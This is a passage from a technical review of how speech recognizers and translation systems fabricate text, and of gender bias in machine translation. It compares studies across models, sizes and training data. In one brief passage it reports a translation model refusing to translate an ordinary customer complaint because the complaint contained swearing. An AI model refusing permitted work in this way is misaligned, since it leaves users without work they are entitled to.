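The first row comes from the human annotators, the second and third from Atwany and colleagues, the fourth from Sridhar and Wu, and the last three from Zolkepli. The newer model fabricated less in every test, though sometimes only slightly. This is fairly good evidence that more training data reduces fabrication on speech, although OpenAI may also have changed how it selected the data. The newer model still produced words for most recordings without speech, and if a lone punctuation mark counts as text, both versions produced text for every clip.

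A larger model can invent text more often than a smaller one when the audio contains no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 fabricated text for 87% of speechless clips, compared with 73% for Whisper small. Large-v3 was also trained on far more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but growth in both size and data did not eliminate the flaw.

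### Indian accents, silence and missing sound

On speech with an Indian accent, Whisper inserted fewer words as it grew from small to medium, but many more at large-v3. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper small inserted 3.22 words for every hundred spoken, medium inserted 1.53 and large-v3 inserted 9.62. None of the five recognizers built on language models inserted more than 3.07. For US accents, Whisper large-v3 inserted only 0.96 words per hundred.

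Insertions are only a rough measure of fabrication, because they include harmless extra words and exclude invented words that the scoring program pairs with spoken ones. Ginjala and colleagues classified 43% of large-v3's insertions on Indian accents as loops, 48% as function words such as "the" and "of", and 9% as changes of content. In one case the speaker said "grow sea monkeys" and the transcript read "go and see what happens".

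The jump to 9.62 may come from very few recordings, as the resampling of these clips suggested. It represents 495 inserted words, and Whisper could write up to 440 pieces of text per clip in this test, so two or three runaway transcripts could account for most of them. The result shows that the larger model can fail badly on accented speech that the medium model handled, but not that Indian speakers face six times as much invented text.

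Adding silence made the pattern even less predictable. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence three quarters as long as each recording, large-v3's insertion rate fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for Indian accents but rose from 0.8% to 22.1% for English speakers from England. With a silence only a quarter as long, Whisper small's word error rate more than quadrupled on the very few African-accented recordings, but longer silences had no such effect. Small changes in a recording can evidently determine whether Whisper invents text, so the group most affected may differ from one test to the next.

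In another test, the researchers blanked out 30% of each Fair-Speech recording. This table compares the results with insertion rates on intact Indian-accented recordings:

| Recognizer | Insertion rate, Indian accents | Words inserted with 30% of the sound missing | Share of these in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 3.22% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.62% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 0.68% | 1,353 | 3% |
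| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 0.72% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 0.82% | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 3.07% | 10,187 | 49–57% |

Size alone predicts little about how much text a recognizer will insert. When sound was missing, the largest Whisper model inserted a fifth as many words as the small one. In the Granite family, however, the larger model inserted more words in both tests, even though the two models share the same encoder. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted the fewest words in both tests, despite having about as many parameters as Whisper large-v3.

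### Design and training data as rival causes

Ginjala and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to design. Qwen3-ASR passes a fairly detailed representation of the sound to its language model, Granite compresses it heavily, and Canary-Qwen falls in between. When sound was missing, looping increased with compression. The encoder-only wav2vec2 produced almost no loops, which fits the view that loops require a component that takes its own output as input. But the recognizers were also trained on different recordings, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the training data from that of the decoder.

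Stock phrases are the clearest sign of the influence of training data. In one experiment, Glazer and colleagues fed half-processed audio from the encoder into Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about sound. "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in its output for 390 of 400 recordings, whether the speech was English, Spanish or Chinese. They suspect that the sentence comes from a collection of recordings for detecting emotion. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio produced the same sentence for a clip with no intelligible speech. No decoder design would produce this sentence unless the model had learned it from data.

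Results from the human-annotated investor calls also weaken a purely architectural explanation. NVIDIA's Parakeet is a transducer, a design that processes the audio in order as it writes. Only 0.2% of its transcripts contained loops, the lowest rate of the seven recognizers, but 33.7% contained fabrications, a higher rate than for Whisper large-v3. Thirteen words and phrases, including "okay", "thank you" and "question", appeared among the fabrications of all seven. Evidently, a recognizer whose design prevents loops can still add familiar phrases. The results also show that fabrication is not confined to OpenAI's models, whatever was true of the commercial services in 2023.

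Design seems to affect how easily a recognizer gets stuck repeating text, while training data seems to affect which phrases it writes and whether it has learned when to write nothing. A proper test would be to train several designs on the same recordings, with and without examples of silence.

Zolkepli warns that training data can also pass the flaw on to new systems. Many developers train recognizers on transcripts written by Whisper, after filtering out those that look fabricated. The remaining data includes few examples where the correct transcript is empty, so the new model may also invent text, even if none of its training transcripts were fabricated. The argument is plausible, but the results so far are mixed. Atwany and colleagues tested a distilled version of Large V2 that was trained on Whisper's transcripts. It fabricated slightly less often than the original on Supreme Court, meeting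 and home recordings, but much more often on air traffic control recordings (29.6% against 19.6%). Whisper large-v3 was also trained mostly on Large V2's transcripts, and it fabricates less than Large V2.

Recent systems differ in how often they invent text. Both sizes of Qwen3-ASR, released in 2026, inserted about one word or fewer per hundred on Indian accents. General models that accept audio can still invent whole sentences. Given a clip with no intelligible speech, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a passage about rising tuition costs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote "She asked if I had seen the movie." *HalluAudio* presents this clip to illustrate errors, so it shows that the failure persisted in these models but not how often it occurred.

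### Whether the remaining errors are harder to notice

A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but has no such clue when an invented sentence fits the conversation. If larger systems invent more fluent text, they could make fewer errors overall but include some that readers are less likely to catch.

The test in which Chen and colleagues labeled foreign speech as English bears on this possibility. People do something similar when they hear "José, can you see" in the American national anthem, a mistake known as a mondegreen. Besides collecting volunteers' ratings of coherence, the researchers measured how surprising a separate language model found each sentence. Lower surprise means more natural English:

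| Parameters | Coherence rating | Surprise (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 1.9 | 1,338 |
| 0.5 billion | 4.1 | 728 |
| 1 billion | 3.5 | 559 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 491 |
| 4 billion | 3.8 | 436 |
| 9 billion | 4.8 | 372 |
| 18 billion | 4.4 | 429 |

Larger models generally wrote more natural English, but most of the increase in human ratings came with the first doubling in size, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored higher than the model eight times its size. Even coherent English was sometimes implausible. The 9-billion-parameter model transcribed an Afrikaans sentence about television as "The door of the red house was fatty, and the squad was very tired." For languages with more training data, the models transcribed the original language despite the false label, so better coverage of a language can prevent this kind of error altogether.

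Glazer and colleagues tested a subtler mistake, in which a recognizer replaces an unexpected word with a likelier one that sounds similar. They created 700 synthetic recordings of sentences such as one with "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 cases (22%) and Qwen2-Audio in 251 (36%). Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder but has a much larger language model as its decoder, which suggests that a stronger decoder can make plausible substitutions more common. However, the two models also differ in training, and the researchers designed the sentences to cause such errors.

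Both the decoder and the encoder contributed to these errors. When the researchers disrupted parts of Whisper's encoder by mixing in its response to white noise, the model wrote the spoken word in 130 of the 153 failed cases. The encoder had apparently already adjusted the sound toward the expected word, so a recognizer could make such mistakes even without a language model attached.

*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) found that Whisper was at least as accurate overall as human listeners at recognizing second-language speech, but that its responses differed substantially in content from theirs, especially in heavy noise. A reader's sense of what is easy to mishear may therefore do little to help them spot Whisper's errors.

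In the investor calls, invented text appeared even in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%. A measure of how predictable the text is barely distinguished those with invented text from the rest, because the invented words were often short and fluent. The best detector for Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, but nearly half of the transcripts it flagged had none.

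However, these fabrications were not becoming more harmful. GPT-4o mini classified more than 38% of large-v2's fabrications as severe, compared with just over a quarter of large-v3's. The newer model mostly added minor words, such as "okay" or "thank you", which blend easily into a business call but often do little damage. The better-supported worry is that plausible errors are harder to find when errors are rare, because users have less reason to check.

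Developers can overlook fabrication too, because the recordings in most benchmarks contain little silence. Zolkepli searched several collections for two clear signs of fabrication: a word or phrase repeated at least six times, or words where a speech detector found no voice. Whisper-style failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of uncut sounds from YouTube. The rate was only 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts as well as YouTube but cuts the recordings to the speech, and 0.01% in clean read speech.

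### Targeted fixes

The simplest remedy is to remove everything except speech before the recognizer receives the recording. Barański and colleagues compared this with other methods on speech that had unrelated sounds before or after it:

| Method | Detected fabrications | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| OpenAI's setting for skipping long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
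| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and stock phrases afterwards | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then deleting loops and stock phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros are weak evidence because the researchers counted only loops and phrases on a list as fabrications, and deleting exactly those items must bring the count to zero. The word error rates are a better guide, and they show that a good speech detector removes most of the problem. Phrase lists can also delete genuine speech, since speakers do say "thank you". Barański and colleagues left such common phrases off their list to avoid this, so some fabrications remain.

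Other researchers have changed the recognizer itself. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrains only three attention heads in each decoder layer, using noise paired with empty transcripts. Attention heads are small components that determine how much weight the model gives each part of its input. The June 2026 work on steering leaves the trained parameters alone and adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering lowered fabrication on audio without speech from 87% to 27% for Whisper large-v3 and from 73% to 14% for Whisper small.

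CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Large V2 whose developers also trained it on noise without speech, had a fabrication rate of 21.4% on the investor calls, compared with 43.8% for the original. Targeted retraining reduced fabrication slightly more on this test than OpenAI's much larger training set did for large-v3. But CrisperWhisper's overall word error rate was 41.1%, against 31.5% for large-v3, so retraining did not provide all the benefits of growth.

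Training on silence can also teach a model to write less even when there is speech to transcribe. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added many recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3, and would have ranked first in a test that contained only silence. But it also returned nothing for 58% of recordings in which someone repeated a word or phrase, and it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases.

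Zolkepli trained a model to distinguish silence from speech that really contains the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". He collected 40,891 of these phrases across 100 languages and generated recordings of them with a speech synthesizer. The model learned from these recordings and from silence paired with empty transcripts. He then trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the spoken examples. The examples reduced fabrication on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved recognition of genuinely spoken phrases in 32.

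The best version wrote words for one of the 42 clips of background hiss (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%), and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. It wrote words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%. Zolkepli had collected many of these recordings because they made a recognizer fail.

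## Invented text in translations

Silent recordings can lead speech recognizers to invent text. Neural translation systems also invent text, even though they almost always have a real sentence to work from. The problem became prominent when they replaced older systems that were less fluent but kept closer to the source.

### Fluent output unrelated to the source

Phrase-based statistical translators built each sentence from a stored table of short phrases and their translations. A language model helped to choose and order the candidates, but nearly all of the output came from phrases in the source. If the table lacked a word, the program usually copied it unchanged. A neural encoder-decoder has no such table, and if it has learned little about the kind of sentence it is translating, the words it has already written can determine most of what follows. The result is fluent English that doesn't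 match the meaning of the source.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems of both designs on one kind of text and tested them on others. These are some of their translations of "Schaue um dich herum", a line from subtitles that means "Look around you":

| Training text | Neural system | Phrase-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
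| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |

Readers can see that "Schaue by dich around" is a failed translation, but they can't tell from the text alone that "Take heed of your own souls" is also wrong. The neural systems also scored lower than the phrase-based ones on unfamiliar text in almost every combination of training and test domains. When trained on medical text and tested on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 BLEU and the phrase-based system scored 10.2.

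Too little training data caused the same failure, and in this case more data fixed it. With about 400,000 words of English–Spanish training text, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. With 6 million words, the translation described a Syrian strategy instead of a Republican one. From about 12 million words, it was correct. On the whole test, the neural system started at 1.6 BLEU, against 16.4 for the phrase-based system. With all 386 million words, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based system 28.4.

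### Detached text, repetition and their causes

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish two forms of fabrication. Detached output is fluent but unrelated to the source. One of their models translated a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Repetitive output repeats the same words. A sentence about production reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a rambling statement about the United States that used "has been" three times.

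A tiny change to the source text can cause a translation system to invent text. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) developed a method for provoking such fabrication and found that many common types of neural translation model were susceptible. Inserting one word at the start of a sentence was the most reliable trigger. Adding artificially altered examples to the training data made fabrication much rarer.

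Raunak and colleagues suspected that models are most likely to invent text when translating sentences they have memorized instead of learned how to translate. They trained ten models on different random samples of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. A pair was probably memorized if models that had seen it in training translated it much better than models that had not. They then inserted common words at the start of the 100 most memorized sentences and of 100 random ones. At least one insertion led to invented text for 51 of the memorized sentences, but for only one of the random ones. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when they counted a translation as memorized only if it matched the reference exactly.

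If this explanation is right, more data alone may not solve the problem. Many words and phrases occur only a few times in any collection, however large, and Raunak and colleagues argue that models will keep memorizing these rare examples.

Mismatched sentence pairs in the training data are another cause of invented text, and larger collections from the internet contain plenty of them. Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 wrong pairs to their training data, or 12% of the total. In one version, they paired each of 21 German sentences with a thousand unrelated English ones. The model then produced repetitive text for 16 of those German sentences. In another version, they paired each of 21 English sentences with a thousand unrelated German ones. This model copied an English sentence from its training data word for word for 8 of 21 German sentences it had never seen. Both effects were weaker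 in translation from English to German, occurring for 10 and 2 sentences out of 21, respectively.

The average score on the ordinary test barely showed this serious flaw. The German-to-English model scored 33.65 BLEU without the wrong pairs, and the models with them scored between 33.3 and 34.0.

Fabrications can also spread from one model to the next, because developers often train translators on the output of other translators. An automatic check flagged 41 suspicious pairs in the original training data. It flagged 120 when a model trained without added errors retranslated the same sentences, and 688 when the model that had learned the 21 repeated English sentences retranslated them.

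### What a larger translator fixed

These experiments used small models and two languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) ran a larger-scale test on M2M, a family of encoder-decoders from Meta that translates between 100 languages. Its three models have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs. The researchers also tested SMaLL100, a 330-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained to imitate the largest M2M model.

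They detected detached output by estimating how much the source sentence had contributed to each translation, compared with the words already written. For repetition, they counted repeated four-word sequences. The table shows the average share of fabricated translations between English and 32 other languages, in both directions:

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource languages | Medium-resource | High-resource |
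|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 0.4 billion | 15.2% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 0.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

Fabrication nearly disappeared in larger models where training data was plentiful. The rate was 87% lower in the largest M2M model than in the smallest for medium-resource languages, but only 26% lower for low-resource ones. The gap between the two groups shrank from 14.9 to 11.2 percentage points, but the low-resource rate went from 60 times the medium-resource rate to 330 times. A few languages account for much of the low-resource average. The median low-resource rate was much lower and did not fall steadily with size. It was 2.9% for the small model, 1.4% for the mid-sized one and 2.2% for the large one.

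In translations out of English, the average rate fell from 6.2% to 3.2% with larger models. Into English, it rose from 1.8% with the small model to 2.3% with the medium one, and the study's other averages imply about 2.5% for the large one. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of translation from Sinhala, offers a plausible explanation. A model that has seen little of the source language but a great deal of English can easily write convincing English unrelated to the source. A larger model may write such English even better without understanding Sinhala any better. Guerreiro and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a few very poorly translated languages could also have caused the increase.

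When neither language was English, the largest model did help with low-resource languages. The rate of invented text was 12.6% with the small model, 12.2% with the medium one and 6.6% with the large one.

SMaLL100 had the fewest parameters of the four, but it fabricated far less than the others in low-resource languages. Its developers trained it on the same number of sentence pairs for every translation direction, so that the major languages did not dominate. They also gave it a decoder with 3 layers instead of 12, which may make it rely more on the encoded source sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues could not separate the two causes, and they warn that fewer fabrications did not always mean better translations. Still, the result shows that data balance and design can matter more than a roughly 30-fold difference in size.

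Some fabrications came directly from the training data. More than one in eight Tamil fabrications contained obscene or abusive language, and the researchers found identical sentences in the web text Meta had used to build the training set. Several models produced the same abusive sentences, and a larger model did not necessarily produce fewer of them.

Unfamiliar subjects had become less of a problem. On medical texts about COVID-19, the large model fabricated 0.6% of translations for low-resource languages, compared with 1.0% on encyclopedia text in the same languages. The researchers suggest that medicine is no longer unfamiliar because the billions of internet sentences used in training cover so many subjects.

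They also tested whether another system could produce better translations where the first had failed. Other M2M models often corrected repetition but were much less successful with detached text, probably because they had learned from the same data. Systems outside that family did better. NLLB, a newer Meta translator with 3.3 billion parameters, generally gave the best replacements for low- and medium-resource languages, even though it is much smaller than the largest M2M model. ChatGPT's replacements contained almost no repetition. Enlarging M2M made fabrication less frequent, but different training data and a different design helped more than additional size in the remaining cases.

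### The six challenges revisited

In 2017, Koehn and Knowles described other weaknesses besides fabrication. To see which of their six challenges remained, Pang, Ye and colleagues turned Llama 2, a general-purpose language model from Meta, into a German-to-English translator in *Salute the Classic* (2024). They compared its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions with ordinary encoder-decoders.

| Challenge | Neural translators in 2017 | Llama 2 translators in 2024 |
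|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar subject matter | Usually worse than phrase-based systems | Better, but still a large drop |
| Need for many sentence pairs | Very poor results with few pairs | Largely solved for major languages |
| Rare words | Weak, especially on verbs and adjectives | Still weak |
| Long sentences | Translations of very long sentences too short | Solved, even for documents of 500 words |
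| Showing which words correspond | Usually possible, with exceptions | Not possible from attention weights |
| Searching for the best translation | Wider searches often gave worse results | Wide searches not retested, but translation is slow |

The language model needed fewer sentence pairs because it had already learned English and German from ordinary text. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with 100,000 pairs and the 13-billion-parameter model with 10,000, and more pairs made both worse. With 10 million pairs, the larger model's score fell from 43.6 to 40.0 BLEU, perhaps because so much additional training disrupted what it had already learned.

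Translations of long texts improved the most. The 7-billion-parameter language model scored 38.4 BLEU on documents of more than 500 words, while the encoder-decoder's score fell to 0.4 on texts of more than 100 words. Pang and colleagues had trained both on single sentences, so the language model's ability to handle documents evidently came from its earlier training.

Two of the challenges that remained can lead directly to invented meanings. A model trained on medical text translated "Tatort", a crime scene, as the scene of an accident. Training on the wrong material hurt legal translation most. A model trained on the Koran scored 40 BLEU points below one trained on law. The 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one but still had large drops when the training material didn't match the subject. When Pang and colleagues trained it on all the subjects together, it beat the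 specialized models on every subject except the Koran, where it was 0.3 points behind. This supports combining larger models with more varied training data.

Translation of rare words seemed to get worse with model size. In one of the rarest groups, which contains only 11 words, the 13-billion model chose the correct translation 12% of the time, the 7-billion model 24% and the encoder-decoder 28%. The larger model had also trained on a tenth as many sentence pairs as the smaller one, so size may not explain the difference. The results are more reliable for the 80 words absent from the frequency count, on which both language models did worse than the encoder-decoder. The 7-billion model was more accurate than the encoder-decoder on most common words.

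The last two challenges partly disappeared because the technology changed. In 2017, researchers hoped that a translator's attention weights would show which source word each output word came from, and the weights did this fairly well for five of six translation directions. In the Llama 2 example that Pang and colleagues examined, the highest weight was on the same source word for nearly every output word, so the weights no longer provide this information. On search, they found that a translation took about 30 seconds with the language model and 0.3 seconds with the encoder-decoder.

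The study added a new challenge, the imbalance of languages in the training text. About 90% of Llama 2's original training text was English, 0.17% German and less than 0.005% Hebrew. Two translators based on Llama 2 that did well in German and Chinese scored only 0.7 and 2.5 BLEU when translating from English into Hebrew. Pang and colleagues reached 19.8 by training on English–Hebrew sentence pairs. Sentence pairs had therefore become less important only for languages that the model could already handle. Llama 2 is much less capable than the models people use for translation in 2026, so the unsolved challenges on this list may have eased further.

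### Language-model translators in 2025 and 2026

For well-resourced languages, fabrication is now rare enough that researchers need hundreds of thousands of sentences to measure it. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) translated about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 0.127% of translations from ALMA-7B-R, a translator based on Llama 2, and 1.74% from NLLB. Native speakers who checked sets of flagged translations confirmed serious errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.

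ALMA's rate was therefore about a fourteenth of NLLB's, but most of the difference came from Chinese. In the other four languages, NLLB fabricated less than four times as often as ALMA, and in Russian the two were fairly close, with 252 and 196 cases. ALMA has about twice as many parameters as NLLB, but it also differs in design and training, so size may not be the reason for its advantage.

Repetition also persisted, accounting for 58% to 86% of ALMA's fabrications, depending on the language, even though Guerreiro and colleagues had found almost no repetition in ChatGPT's output two years earlier. Translators built on language models can still get stuck repeating text, as can speech recognizers built on them.

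Tang and colleagues then reduced the rate without enlarging the model. They had ALMA translate millions of sentences, collected its fabrications, and generated 40 alternatives for each. They kept the alternative closest in meaning to the source and trained ALMA to prefer it to the fabrication. Training on about 16,600 such pairs cut the rate by 96%, to 0.005%. The rate also fell by 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not part of this training. Translation quality dropped slightly, but recovered almost completely when the researchers mixed in examples of good translation. They used the same detector to select the training examples and measure the result, so the reduction may be overstated. With a less strict definition of fabrication, the rate fell by about 75%, still far more than it did for low-resource languages when M2M grew.

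Rates for rare languages and dialects are much higher. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) examines translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction from five language models. With ordinary instructions, typically 15 to 17% of translations contained fabricated or inconsistent content. Adding guidance on the dialect to the instructions lowered this to 12.6 to 13.8%. These figures resemble M2M's averages for low-resource languages, but the annotators counted milder errors than Guerreiro's detectors did, so the comparison can't be used to judge whether the problem has improved since 2023.

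In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic information in 36 languages. They counted a language as supported if a model seldom returned nothing, refused, repeated itself or used the wrong language. GPT-5.4-mini met this standard for all 36 languages in both directions, but a model can meet it with fluent text that is unrelated to the source. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating from English into rare languages such as Dinka. Bansal and colleagues interpret such low scores from language models as a sign of fabrication.

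Language models also fail in ways that older translation systems did not. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) describes models that invent words when translating into Irish. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji, both always wrote Sorani, another variety of Kurdish. In 2023, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not translate a sentence into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues distinguish such failures to follow the instruction from failures to follow the source text. They found that existing benchmarks exposed neither kind in current models, and built a harder one from 5,435 human-checked examples.

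In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) studied these failures at the translation company Language Weaver. One model refused to translate a complaint about a file that would not open, because the complaint contained swearing. Another, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, produced a note that fractions need no translation, followed by a translation. Such replies are easy to spot and probably result more from training for conversation than from a lack of scale.

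Smaller additions are harder to catch. In one Dutch translation, the English phrase "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became North Korea's program. The addition may have been correct, but the English sentence did not name a country. Software that compares the overall meaning of two sentences tends to miss such additions because nearly everything else matches. Vasileva and Sim found that Language Weaver's own quality checker rated some translations with additions as good when human reviewers did not.

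Developers cannot penalize every added word, because human translators also add words to help their readers, for example by spelling out an abbreviation. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues had people mark the invented passages in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs to help train better detectors.

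## Gender in translation

The grammar of the target language sometimes forces a translator to add information. The English word "doctor" doesn't specify gender, but Spanish requires a choice between "el doctor" and "la doctora". Translation systems tend to choose the masculine form, or the form that fits a stereotype about the job. They learned this pattern from their training text. Missing data is not the main cause, because the problem occurs even between major languages and with everyday words.

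### Ignored evidence and defaults

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The doctor needs help, so "her" refers to the doctor, who must be a woman. A correct Spanish translation begins with "La doctora", while a stereotyped one makes the doctor male ("el doctor") and the nurse female ("la enfermera"). Spanish can translate "her" with a pronoun that is the same for men and women, in which case nothing else in the translation would alert the reader to the mistake.

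In that case the system ignored evidence of gender in the sentence. "The doctor asked the nurse for help" contains no such evidence, but Spanish still requires a gender for both people, and "el doctor" might well be right. The problem appears only over many sentences, when a system defaults to making nearly every such doctor a man.

A more capable model could learn to use gender clues in a sentence and still keep its defaults when there are none. Training rewards a model for working out whom "her" refers to, because that makes the correct translation easier to predict. But training on more of the same text doesn't change the default for sentences without clues, as in the earlier example of doctors who are "he" 80% of the time.

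### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky and colleagues built a test called WinoMT from 3,888 English sentences like the one about the doctor. Each mentions people by their roles, usually occupations, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. People agree on which one about 95% of the time. The sentences include almost equal numbers of men and women, plus 240 people of unspecified gender. They are also balanced between roles that fit US employment statistics, such as a female nurse, and roles that go against them, such as a female doctor. A program finds the occupation in the translation and works out its gender from the article or the word's ending. Its results matched native speakers' judgments 87% of the time, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

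The test's main results are accuracy, which is the share of people who keep the right gender, and the stereotype gap, which is accuracy on stereotyped roles minus accuracy on unstereotyped ones. Three imaginary systems show why both are necessary:

| What the system does | Accuracy, stereotyped roles | Accuracy, unstereotyped roles | Stereotype gap | Choice when there is no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
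| Always writes the masculine | 50% | 50% | 0 points | masculine |
| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 100 points | stereotype |
| Follows the pronoun, otherwise writes the masculine | 100% | 100% | 0 points | masculine |

The first system has no stereotype gap, even though it ignores every pronoun. The third gets the gender right in every sentence that makes it clear, but uses masculine forms for everyone else.

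Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial translators and two research models. These are the commercial results:

| Target language | Google Translate, accuracy | Google Translate, stereotype gap | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 21.3 | 59.4% |
| French | 63.6% | 26.7 | 63.6% |
| Italian | 39.6% | 21.5 | 42.4% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 11.4 | 39.7% |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 10.8 | 41.3% |
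| Hebrew | 53.7% | 37.8 | 53.7% |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 16.1 | 49.8% |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 74.1% |

A system that always used the masculine would score about 47%. In Italian, Russian and Ukrainian, even the best system scored lower, partly because the program counts a translation as wrong if it cannot determine the gender. All six systems did better on stereotyped roles in every language tested. The smallest gap, 5.3 points, was in SYSTRAN's Arabic translations, but SYSTRAN also did far worse on women than on men in Arabic, so it probably resembled the first imaginary system more than the third.

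The researchers then added "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. A stereotyped adjective evidently influenced the translator in many cases where the pronoun had not.

### Language models on the same sentences

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested translation from English into Italian, measuring separately whether models ignored evidence of gender and which gender they defaulted to without it. They gave each model the same sentence once with "he" and once with "she", and counted the pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender. To find the default, they replaced the pronoun with "they" and counted how often the occupation was translated as masculine.

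| Model | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Correct pairs | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| NLLB | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not measured |

The first three are language models with 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on ordinary text and translations, which improved its translations overall but not its handling of gender. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The tuning nearly tripled the share of correct pairs, but the model still used the masculine three quarters of the time when there was no clue to gender. The smaller mBART, an encoder-decoder, did slightly better than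 TowerInstruct on pairs.

TowerBase had already begun to use the pronoun internally. In one attention head, the weight on "she" while the model wrote the occupation rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. But only TowerInstruct's translations improved, and Manna and colleagues do not know which part of instruction tuning caused this. The improvement came with an eight-point drop in accuracy on men.

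The stereotype gap does not show this improvement, because accuracy rose by about the same amount on both kinds of role. The gap was 25 points for Llama 2 and 26 for TowerInstruct.

Newer language models can be much better at using evidence of gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) tested translation from German, where the noun usually shows the person's gender. Google Translate still turned "die Managerin" (a female manager) into "el gerente" (a male manager) in Spanish. On 288 sentences, Google's accuracy in Spanish was 67% and GPT-4o-mini's was 96%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy in all seven target languages, though only 55% in Russian. SYSTRAN, which partly relies on hand-written grammar rules, reached 94% in Spanish, so using such clear evidence does not require a large language model. These scores are not comparable with WinoMT's, because WinoMT tests translation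 from English, where the system has to work out the gender from a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence.

### Larger and smaller models

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran WinoMT on eight language models. The table shows the average stereotype gap over seven languages for seven of them, with Google's 2019 average for the same languages:

| System | Average stereotype gap (points) |
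|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2019 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 39 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 15 |

The gap was largest for the largest Llama model, but smaller for GPT-4.1 than for its mini version. Only o4-mini had a smaller gap than Google Translate had six years earlier.

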